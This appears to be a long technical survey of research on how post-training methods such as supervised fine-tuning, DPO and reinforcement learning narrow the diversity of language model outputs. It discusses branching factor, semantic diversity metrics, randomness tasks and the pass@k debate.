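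Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective. Their equation also implies that collapse keeps slowing when rewards are equal. The advantage of both correct answers equals the remaining share of wrong ones, so the drift weakens as the model improves. Starting from the values above, the odds of A over B rise from 1.5 to about 5.4 by the time wrong answers have fallen to 0.25%. Variety falls substantially, but B still makes up about 16% of the answers.

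A KL penalty changes the end point of training. Sinha and colleagues write that it only opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning. But when outputs have equal rewards, any positive penalty weight β is enough in theory to eventually return their odds to the starting ratio. With a small β, that may take longer than any practical training run, which would fit the collapsed runs in the experiment with 1s and 2s.

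Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, proposes a cause for the increase in model confidence. A model represents each text as a list of numbers, called a feature vector, which it uses to score possible next tokens. In two models of about 3 billion parameters, the vectors of different texts pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66 (1 would mean the same direction). An update that rewards a token in one context therefore tends to raise its probability in other contexts too. Sampled tokens are mostly those the model already favoured, so rewarding them makes it more confident in general. The proof covers only one of the two components of each update, and it applies to answers with a positive reward.

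An older explanation is that the direction of the KL divergence causes this concentration. The reverse form, KL(π ‖ G), averages over the model's own answers, so a good answer that the model never tries barely affects it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as mode seeking. The forward form, KL(G ‖ π), averages over G and penalises the model for missing any of G's peaks, which encourages mode covering. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of alternative solutions in reasoning models to the reverse form and proposes training with an approximation of the forward form.

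GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the contrast matters only when a model is too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. A language model can represent both peaks, so fully minimising either divergence would lead to the same G. In their experiments, replacing the reverse penalty with a forward one did not by itself preserve variety. That result doesn't refute *Beyond Mode Collapse*, whose method also changes the target, making it proportional to the rewards of the sampled answers. The reply also concerns the endpoint of training, while the mode-seeking account is mostly about how the model changes along the way.

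If the objective causes this concentration, changing the reward should help, and two groups have tried it. GX-Chen and colleagues add a bonus for good answers that the starting model rarely produces. A bonus of β ln 15 for the unusual method in the two-method example makes both methods equally likely, and at β = 0.01 that bonus is only 0.027. With this change, many runs in the number experiment produced 1s and 2s almost equally often. The evidence is weaker for creative prompts. A model trained with one version of the method gave an average of 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 4.0 for both the base model and ordinary GRPO. But its score on a meaning-based measure of diversity was 0.193, the same as GRPO's and below the base model's 0.220.

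Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often the outcome appears in the current group of samples, a method they call inverse probability scaling. This cancels the factor pᵢ, so the stable distribution gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. In a simulated two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one region, while the modified version found all four. The method requires a program that can tell whether two answers count as the same outcome. An answer with half the maximum reward would also be half as common as the best one, which may be useful in a search for new molecules but not in customer service.

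### Entropy per token and the branching factor

Testing these accounts on real models calls for a measure of concentration. For a single step, the standard one is the entropy of the next-token distribution:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

In the earlier example with Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, the entropy is 0.83 at T = 1 and 0.44 at T = 0.5. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of options, which is 2.30 at T = 1 and 1.55 at T = 0.5. It would be 3 if the three tokens were equally likely, and 1 if one token had probability 1.

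The branching factor extends this to a whole text of N tokens. The entropy of the full text is the sum of the average entropies at each step, and

B = exp(H(text) / N)

All possible texts form a tree that splits at every token. If every split had B equally likely branches, a tree N tokens deep would have Bᴺ complete paths. B is the value that makes a random choice among these paths as uncertain as the model's real output.

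Calculating the branching factor exactly is impossible because there are too many possible texts. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimate it from 50 sampled answers per prompt, normally at a temperature of 1 with top-p truncation at 0.9. For short answers, they calculate the entropy at every step from the tokens that survive truncation. This takes too much memory for long answers, so they instead average −ln(probability) over the sampled tokens. The value for a single token may be above or below the entropy, but the researchers prove that these differences average out to zero as the text gets longer. They average the results over the 50 answers, take the exponential, and then average over prompts.

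The estimates tend to be too low, because 50 samples miss many rare continuations and truncation removes others. Wherever the top token has a probability of at least 0.9, truncation leaves only that token and the measured entropy is zero. Comparisons between model families are unreliable, because a vocabulary of longer tokens divides the same text into fewer steps. An average can also hide where the choices occur. For example, the branching factor is 2 both for two equally likely tokens at each of two steps and for four equally likely tokens followed by a step with no choice. The measure also does not distinguish a change of meaning from a change of wording.

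### How far post-training narrows the output

Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained models, mainly from the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions, writing news articles and stories, writing with banned words, and continuing a string of random tokens. The base models usually had a branching factor two to five times that of their post-trained versions. At the first tokens, it could be ten times as high, at about 12 compared with 1.2. If those values held for five tokens, the base model would have the equivalent of about 249,000 equally likely openings and the post-trained model about 2.5.

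Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt. It accounted for nearly 80% or more of the four factors' measured effect on every task. The gap was smaller in OLMo-2, a family of open models. However, the post-trained models received their prompts in the official chat format, which marks where the user's message ends and the answer begins, so the comparison changes both the input and the weights.

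A narrow distribution should make the decoder's settings matter less, because raising the temperature brings in few alternatives. Yang and colleagues tested this on 200 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They compared a more restrictive setting (T = 0.6, top-p 0.9) with plain sampling at T = 1.

| Model | Accuracy, cautious setting | Accuracy, plain sampling | Relative loss |
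|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |

In both pairs the post-trained model lost less. The researchers say in their summary that base models lost up to 31% and post-trained models under 10%, but the second number is inconsistent with their own figures. The larger Instruct model and a reasoning model stayed below 10%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost almost 20%, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter base model. Users of small post-trained models still have good reason to choose the temperature carefully.

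The branching factor predicts these four losses better than whether a model was post-trained. At the cautious setting, it was 1.28 for the larger Instruct model, 1.31 for both the larger base model and the smaller Instruct model, and 1.35 for the smaller base model. These small differences compound with length. Over 200 tokens, a branching factor of 1.31 instead of 1.28 makes the effective number of texts about a hundred times as large. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and the reasoning model does not fit the pattern, with a lower branching factor than any of them (1.23) and a loss of 10%. The test measures how average accuracy changes with the decoder, not how much runs vary at a fixed setting.

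### Narrowing during generation and narrowing by training

The branching factor usually falls as a text gets longer, in both base and post-trained models. This happens even when the prompt is a string of random tokens, which gives the model no task or topic to work out. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish self-narrowing, in which a model becomes more predictable as it continues its own text, from the effect of post-training.

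To separate the two, the researchers kept each model fixed and changed only the text it was continuing. They compared its ordinary output with what it wrote after they replaced its first 30 or 60 tokens with the same number of random tokens. The branching factor jumped at the point of replacement, then generally fell again as the model added its own tokens. This happened in both base and post-trained models, but the branching factor of the post-trained models stayed much lower and fell again faster. For one post-trained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it was so low throughout (about 1.1 to 1.4) that noise may have distorted the curve.

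The renewed fall is more informative than the jump, which would be weak evidence on its own because random tokens would disrupt any model's predictions. The fall occurred in models that had never been post-trained, so post-training cannot be its only cause.

Less artificial surprises had a similar effect. In a simulated planning task, models received messages from their environment. The branching factor was higher after a message that upset the plan, such as news that a cart was blocking a warehouse robot's route, than after a message that everything was going as expected. The increase was smallest, and sometimes close to zero, in the most heavily post-trained models. An agent's behaviour may therefore be least predictable just after something goes wrong, although the experiment measured only the next tokens, not whether the agent recovered.

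Yang and colleagues also asked whether post-training creates new sequences with few likely continuations or steers the model toward ones the base model already has. They had the base model Llama-3-70B answer general instructions. Whenever its top token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word, and the base model then continued. Most of these interventions came early in the answer. The base model's branching factor dropped quickly afterwards. On MMLU it dropped more slowly but still clearly. They interpret this to mean that a few stylistic openers, such as "Sure", are enough to narrow a base model's outputs in the way typical of post-trained models.

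The result shows that a base model can produce narrow continuations without any change to its weights, but it is less clear that style is the reason. The smaller model supplied words exactly where the base model was least certain, so some of the drop may come from fixing those words at all, regardless of their style. Taking the words from a second base model instead would help separate these explanations.

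### Which training stage narrows most

Comparing training stages requires intermediate versions of a model, which few developers release. OLMo-2's developers did release them, and Yang and colleagues measured the model's branching factor on story writing. In the 7-billion-parameter version, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

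The researchers repeated the test on checkpoints from RLHFlow, a public project that applied several training methods to the same fine-tuned model. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. DPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, each lowered it further to 2.17. Measured as entropy, supervised fine-tuning accounted for about 87% of the total reduction. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects new preference data from the current model's answers avoided part of the drop that followed supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that new samples expose the model to good answers missing from a fixed set of preference pairs, but they did not test this separately.

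These comparisons use only 11 story plots and count tokens, so they cannot show which stage reduces variety in meaning the most. They do show that the theory of reinforcement learning cannot explain all of the narrowing, because supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward and no KL penalty, was the largest source of it in two of the three cases. The training rule for supervised fine-tuning corresponds to the forward KL divergence, which favors covering every mode of the examples. The resulting distribution is still narrow if the examples are much more alike than the text the base model learned from, as they would be if most of them followed the conventions of a helpful assistant. Even if a developer removed every cause of collapse from the reinforcement learning stage, that stage would then still start with a model that had already lost much of its variety.

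## Loss of variety in meaning after post-training

The branching factor does not distinguish a loss of ideas from a loss of alternative wordings, and either can occur without the other. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions and the variety of complete outputs differently. Researchers study complete outputs by sampling several answers to one prompt and measuring how much the answers differ.

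### Words, meaning and stance

Suppose a model answers "Should cities ban cars from their centres?" several times. "Yes, exhaust fumes harm people" and "Yes, traffic pollutes the air" differ mainly in wording. "Yes, it would free land for housing" gives a different reason, so its meaning differs too. "No, shops would lose customers" takes a different stance.

Distinct n-grams measure variety of words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and the simplest score divides the number of different n-grams by the total. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain six two-word runs, four of them different, for a score of 0.67. "Time is a river" and "The hours flow like water" contain seven, all different, and score 1, although this pair expresses one idea and the other pair expresses two. Longer texts repeat more n-grams by chance. The expectation-adjusted version (EAD) corrects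 for this by dividing the number of different n-grams, U, by the number that T random draws from a vocabulary of V entries would produce, where T is the total number of n-grams:

EAD = U / (V · [1 − (1 − 1/V)ᵀ])

Embedding distance measures how much a set of answers varies in meaning. A separate network converts each answer into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the score is the average over all pairs. A score of 0 means the network detects no difference in meaning among the answers.

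The Vendi score turns the same cosines into an effective number of different outputs. For K answers, the cosines form a K × K table. After division by K, the table has eigenvalues λᵢ that add up to one, and

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If eight of 16 answers are copies of one text and the other eight are copies of an unrelated text, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5 and the score is 2. If the split is 15 to one, the score is 1.26. Answers to the same prompt share a topic, so their embeddings are fairly similar even when their ideas differ, and the score is therefore not a count of ideas. Sixteen answers with different ideas but a cosine of 0.7 between every pair would score only 3.9.

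Contradiction scores come closest to measuring stance. A classifier trained for natural language inference (NLI) estimates the probabilities that one sentence implies or contradicts another. The similarity of two answers is the probability of implication minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both orders, and the diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity. The score is near 0 if the answers imply one another, near 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if contradiction is more likely than implication on average. It is coarse because two answers that disagree about a minor fact may score the same as two with opposite conclusions.

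### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) made an influential early comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RLHF. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the RLHF model's summaries more often, both for Reddit posts and for news articles, which neither model had seen in training. The researchers then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much less varied, as measured by wording and embedding distance, but contradiction scores did not differ meaningfully.

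The paper concludes that RLHF generalises better than supervised fine-tuning but reduces diversity, though both claims need some qualification. Both models lost about as much quality from Reddit posts to news articles, so the RLHF model did better on news mainly because it was already better on Reddit posts. The drop was clearly smaller with RLHF only on a difficult set of multi-step instructions. The loss of diversity appeared only in summarisation. Initial tests on instruction-following models found no meaningful difference in diversity, which Kirk and colleagues attribute to metrics designed for short texts.

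RLHF summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, as if the model had settled into one style. Best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest, did not have this effect on the word and embedding measures, so the reward model's scores alone cannot explain it. In theory, a stronger KL penalty should preserve more variety, but Kirk and colleagues found that increasing it reduced both the quality of summaries and their variety for a given post, perhaps because their runs stopped well short of the theoretical optimum.

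Because the comparison starts from a fine-tuned model, it leaves open how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss from the base model onward. They used 13 checkpoints from the open model family Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and three come from the Think line, which produces a reasoning model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Three more come from the Instruct line, which goes through the same stages but answers directly. The other six, called RL-Zero, were trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mix.

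The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, most with about 500 prompts. The tasks included summarisation, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. For the Think models they removed the chain of thought and compared only the final answers. The table shows the change in embedding distance, averaged over all tasks, as a percentage of the base model's value.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
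|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. Word variety did not show the same decline. On story prompts, Think's EAD score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models use varied vocabulary to express the same content. Part of the rise in EAD could be because base models sometimes repeat phrases within a text, which lowers their score. Someone who measured only word variety would have concluded that post-training made the stories more diverse.

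Think lost the most variety in meaning on TruthfulQA (79%), which tests common misconceptions, and PRISM (78%), a set of conversations about contested values. Its answers to PRISM prompts still contradicted one another on balance, while Instruct's did not. The researchers cannot tell whether Think's contradictions reflect several coherent stances or inconsistency in the model.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to training data. Think and Instruct go through the same three stages, but Think loses most of its variety at supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct loses a substantial part at DPO. Think's roughly 2.3 million fine-tuning examples came from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's came from a broader set of sources. This left little variety for DPO to remove in Think and much more in Instruct.

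Instruct's starting point complicates the comparison, because it was fine-tuned from the Think checkpoint that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model. The 38% loss in the table is therefore a net figure. Variety fell to 38% of the base level in the first round of fine-tuning, then rose to 62% in the second. Supervised fine-tuning thus reduced variety with one dataset and increased it with another, which is good evidence that it does not always narrow a model. But the result does not show which property of the data was responsible, because the second dataset had more sources, left out the reasoning traces, and added examples of calling software functions. To isolate the effect of the number of teachers, researchers would have to fine-tune copies of the same base model on datasets that differ only in that respect.

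The two lines finish with similar variety, so Karouzos and colleagues infer that data affects when the loss occurs and how sharp it is, but not the final level. The shared checkpoint also weakens this inference, because two models with a common ancestor, a similar recipe and the same size might end up alike for other reasons.

Another limitation is that the researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. Temperature has less effect on models whose outputs already vary little, so the percentages may understate the loss that users would see at each model's recommended setting.

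The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety without a KL penalty, but this is weaker evidence for skipping the earlier stages than it appears, because the models improved little on some tasks. They solved between 49.8% and 61.0% of GSM8K problems, depending on the version, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. On story prompts, a language model judge preferred them to the base model only about half the time, while it preferred Think and Instruct to the base model more than 97% of the time. It is therefore unclear how much variety would remain if reinforcement learning alone brought the base model to Think's level. The amount of variety kept also depended on the type of reward. Models trained to follow instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and those trained on code kept 88%.

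### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer

A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually become less varied, because wrong answers differ from right ones and from one another. Few users would want that variety back. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing on six tasks with checkable answers. They calculated the embedding distance once over all 16 answers (Dₐ) and once over only the correct ones (D_c). The share of the loss that is real narrowing is

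[D_c(base) − D_c(post-trained)] / [Dₐ(base) − Dₐ(post-trained)]

For example, if post-training reduced Dₐ from 0.30 to 0.10 and D_c from 0.20 to 0.08, the share would be 0.12 / 0.20, or 60%. The removal of wrong answers would account for the other 40%.

The measured share was 83% on IFEval, which checks whether a text follows instructions about its form, such as a word limit. It was 57% to 64% on the mathematics tasks, 38% on MBPP, which consists of short programming exercises, and under 10% on HumanEval, another programming test. This order makes sense because a text can meet a word limit in many ways, so the base model's correct answers can lose a lot of variety, whereas many small programming tasks have one obvious solution.

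The HumanEval figure probably understates the narrowing, because the embedding network was built for prose and may miss differences between programs. The average distance between the syntax trees of correct programs, which show structure apart from wording, was 0.53 for Think on HumanEval and 0.89 for the base model on MBPP. These numbers come from different benchmarks, so the gap is not a measured loss, but it suggests that Think's correct programs are more similar in structure than the base model's.

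The split is also approximate because a prompt counts towards D_c only if the model answered it correctly at least twice. The base model's average may therefore cover mostly easy questions, while the post-trained model's average includes more of the hard ones. In mathematics, D_c also measures how much a model's explanations of the same final number vary. A reasoning model could explore several methods in its chain of thought and then write up each one in much the same way.

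Users who want many good answers may still gain from post-training, even if the good answers are more alike. Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which eight run and all eight do different things, while a post-trained model writes 30 that run and do 15 different things. The post-trained model repeats itself more but produces nearly twice as many distinct working programs. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) observed this pattern in Llama-based models in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They gave the models 108 programming prompts that specified an input format but no goal, then ran the programs to see which worked and whether their outputs differed. When they counted only working programs, models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning had more variety per attempt than base models or models with supervised fine-tuning alone. Among the working programs,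 however, the models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning produced more duplicates than the supervised models.

### Quality control and homogenization

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that post-training mostly removes unhelpful text and combines the remaining information into longer answers. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones. On the contested questions, word overlap between repeated answers rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model, and average length rose from 37 to 412 words. On the open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of it the chat answer covered. When the chat answer left something out, the base answer was usually unhelpful.

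Stances changed in a similar way. The base model mostly answered the contested questions with either yes or no, and its five answers to the same question often disagreed. The chat model mostly presented both sides, and did so consistently. In the terms Lake and colleagues adopt, the model lost distributional pluralism, in which different views appear in different answers, and gained Overton pluralism, in which one answer covers the range of reasonable views. Someone who asks once therefore gets a better and more reliable answer.

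The argument works best for questions that a survey of views can answer. A story has one plot and a recommendation usually names one choice, so neither can combine the alternatives from many samples. The evidence also depends on GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness, and GPT-4 may rate base model answers lower because they don't sound like an assistant's.

If post-training only changed which view a model gives by default, users could still ask for the others. Lake and colleagues showed that prompting can make a base model imitate a chat model, but their result does not show that prompting can undo the effects of post-training. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether a post-trained model can still adopt a view that training disfavoured. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism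 versus collectivism, and trained models to choose one side. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With further training, they increasingly chose it even when the prompt described the opposite principle and told them to follow it.

In most of these failures, the models could no longer identify which option matched the requested principle; refusal explains only a small share. Further training on that identification task alone restored much of the ability and changed the default view little. The training was deliberately one-sided, so the size of the effect does not carry over to commercial models, which learn from many mixed signals. The experiment still shows that post-training can remove a view from the default answer and also prevent users from getting it when they ask for it.

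The best-known evidence for homogenization comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, selected 100, and sampled 50 answers to each from every model at a temperature of 1. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average cosine similarity between answers was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average cosine similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same sentence word for word when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

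Whether a cosine of 0.8 is high depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers, but most of those pairs respond to different requests, and the researchers describe the figure as a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) calculates a stricter baseline from the original models' answers, using pairs that respond to the same request with different ideas. These pairs had a median cosine of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on whether ideas were identified by a language model or by clustering the embeddings, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the baseline share, a substantial difference but far smaller than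 the comparison with random pairs suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the original study's main example, in which metaphors about time appeared to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In the original models' answers, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving, alongside many other rare images. This corrects the two-group description, but the answers still show little variety. People often compare time to a river too, and neither study has a reliable sample of human answers to the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues were also able to increase the measured variety by rewording the prompt.

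The Hivemind results have a more basic limitation as evidence about post-training, because they do not compare base models with their post-trained versions. The river metaphor may already dominate the text that base models learn from. The Olmo 3 experiment compares base and post-trained models, and its support for each view varies by task. Quality control explains most of the measured loss of variety on HumanEval but little of it on IFEval. The calculation cannot separate out the effect of quality control for stories and contested values, where the worry about homogenization is greatest, because these tasks have no correct answers to filter by. Lake and colleagues' evidence about broader answers applies to contested questions but not to stories. The case for real homogenization is therefore strongest in creative writing, where the embedding distance fell by 63% and readers get one plot at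 a time, although the judge clearly preferred the resulting stories.

### Effects on majority voting

Variety also matters when a system samples several answers and combines them. On GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues found that a majority vote over 16 answers improved on a single greedy answer by only 0.4% for Think, compared with 24% for the base model and 22% to 26% for the RL-Zero models. They explain that 16 nearly identical correct answers contain no independent evidence.

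The loss of variety has made repeated sampling less useful here mainly because Think's first answer is usually right. Think solves 93% of the problems with one answer, so voting could add at most seven points. The base model solves 56% with one answer, and its errors are often scattered across different wrong numbers, so the correct number can win the vote. Even with voting, the base model scores well below a single answer from Think.

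Comparing models at equal accuracy is more informative. On an algebra benchmark, the RL-Zero model for mathematics and Think with its reasoning suppressed both solved about 49% of the problems. Voting added 15% for the RL-Zero model and 7% for Think, and the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied as Think's. A vote counts only final answers, so varied explanations of the same number cannot affect it directly. The gain from voting depends on how often the correct number is the most common answer to questions that the model sometimes gets wrong, and this may happen more often when explanations are more varied.

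Voting made every model worse on TruthfulQA. Its questions invite a popular misconception, which tends to win the vote when it is a model's most likely answer. Karouzos and colleagues describe this as collapse amplifying an error. But the base model also got worse, so post-training cannot be the only cause. On such questions, agreement across samples is poor evidence that an answer is true.

### Tasks that need randomness

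Some tasks have no best answer and require an unpredictable one. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked Llama 3.1 and four post-trained versions of it for a random integer from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 answers from each. The base models already had a slight preference for 7. Post-training greatly increased that preference, and Llama-Instruct, the developer's own post-trained version, answered 7 most of the time. By a standard measure of distance, the post-trained models were about ten or more times as far from a uniform distribution as the base models.

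When the prompt asked for ten numbers in a row, some post-trained models with 70 billion parameters came closer to equal frequencies than the base model by avoiding repeats. Only about one in 650 truly random sequences of this kind has no repeated number, and three repeats is the most common outcome. Three repeats was also the most common outcome for the base models, but for every post-trained model it was no repeats. Counting only how often each number appears would not have revealed this difference.

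Unpredictability can be useful, for example in games. West and Potts had models play rock paper scissors and a version of hide and seek against a program that knew the probability of each move the model might make and chose the best reply. The table gives the win percentage minus the loss percentage for the 70-billion-parameter models. Tulu is an openly documented post-training recipe, so its stages can be compared.

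| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe with reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In hide and seek, supervised fine-tuning accounts for more than half of the drop from the base model to the full post-training recipe. In rock paper scissors, the post-trained models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, but the base models did not consistently show this pattern. Human judges in a small contest found the base models' poems the most original and the post-trained models' poems more pleasant to read. Losing variety is more serious when a model has to vary its own behaviour, as in bargaining or creative work, than when an application needs a random number,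 which ordinary software can supply.

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) studied how models' random choices depend on wording. They gave models 15 tasks, such as rolling a die or picking a prime number under 50, and started each answer with one of 100 phrases, some playful and some formal. They tested the base model and three post-training stages of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3. In the base models, the distribution of numbers varied widely with the opening phrase. A model might produce 7 most often after one phrase and 1 after another. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly all phrases led to the same distribution. DPO and reinforcement learning then concentrated more probability on its main peaks, which made the choices less random.

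Samanta and colleagues compare this process to a crystal growing from a seed, because the distribution after fine-tuning closely resembles one that the base model already produced for some opening phrase. But they chose that "seed" afterwards, as the closest match among 100 candidates, so some resemblance was likely anyway. The evidence that the phrases converge is stronger than the evidence for where that convergence comes from. The comparison also fits less well when there are many possible answers. For random integers from 1 to 500, the later stages did not concentrate probability on the seed's main peaks.

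## Whether reinforcement learning adds solutions or makes known ones dependable

Post-training that narrows a model's outputs may discard rare correct solutions along with the mistakes. Researchers have studied this most closely for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a program can check the answers to its tasks. RLVR usually raises the share of first attempts that succeed. The model could be finding new solutions, or it could be producing ones it already had more often. In the second case, someone with a reliable checker could have obtained the same answers by sampling the base model enough times.

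### The sharpening argument

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RLVR only makes known solutions more frequent, an effect that researchers call sharpening. Their argument runs as follows:

1. RLVR raises pass@1, or average accuracy.
2. As the number of attempts k grows, the base model catches up, and its pass@k overtakes that of the trained model.
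3. If a model solves a problem at least once in a few hundred attempts, the problem is within its abilities.
4. Training therefore made existing solutions more frequent and added none.

The evidence covers models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tasks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In each area, the trained models solved more problems than their base models when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, and fewer when k was large. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. Training a 7-billion-parameter model produced more Minerva problems with success rates near 1 and more with a rate of 0, but fewer with rates of 0.1 or 0.2. On AIME'24, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

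A correct final answer doesn't prove that a model can solve a problem, because faulty reasoning can reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind rare successes. Of 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved in under 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one valid chain, as did five of six on AIME'24. The curves for programming had the same shape as those for math, and a program is very unlikely to pass its tests by luck.

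They also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, using perplexity, the exponential of the average −ln(probability) per token. The perplexities of these answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so the trained model's answers were typical of what the base model writes. But this test covered only two problems.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on easier problems. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter base model got 29 GSM8K problems wrong that it got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 at least once when given 64 samples per problem. However, its average success rate on them was 23.5%, so it could already solve them fairly often.

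Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow. pass@k is an average over questions, so a lower value at large k shows only that the model lost more questions than it gained during training. It is also hard to define a solution that the base model lacks. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so without truncation a base model could in principle produce any text. "Adding" a solution can therefore only mean raising its probability from a level too low to sample in practice to a usable one. Experiments measure such low probabilities poorly. If a model has a 0.001 probability of solving a question on each attempt, 256 attempts will all fail 77% of the time.

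### Lucky answers and longer training

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the chain of thought and the answer are both correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each chain several times.

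On ordinary pass@k, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its RLVR-trained version, as usual. On CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. AIME 2025 was released after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

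These results weaken the claim that base models can do everything their trained versions can, but they depend on the judge's verdicts. Wen and colleagues confirmed some of those verdicts by hand, but a judge that requires complete working may still mark down a base model for terse writing as well as for bad reasoning. Hand checks by Yue and colleagues support the claim about base models, though they covered far fewer problems.

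Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours valid reasoning even though it rewards only final answers. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For example, assume a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If a fifth of the reasoning chains are valid, and valid chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 30% of the time, the average reward is 0.42. The expected score is then +0.97 for a valid chain and −0.24 for a flawed one, so training makes valid chains more common.

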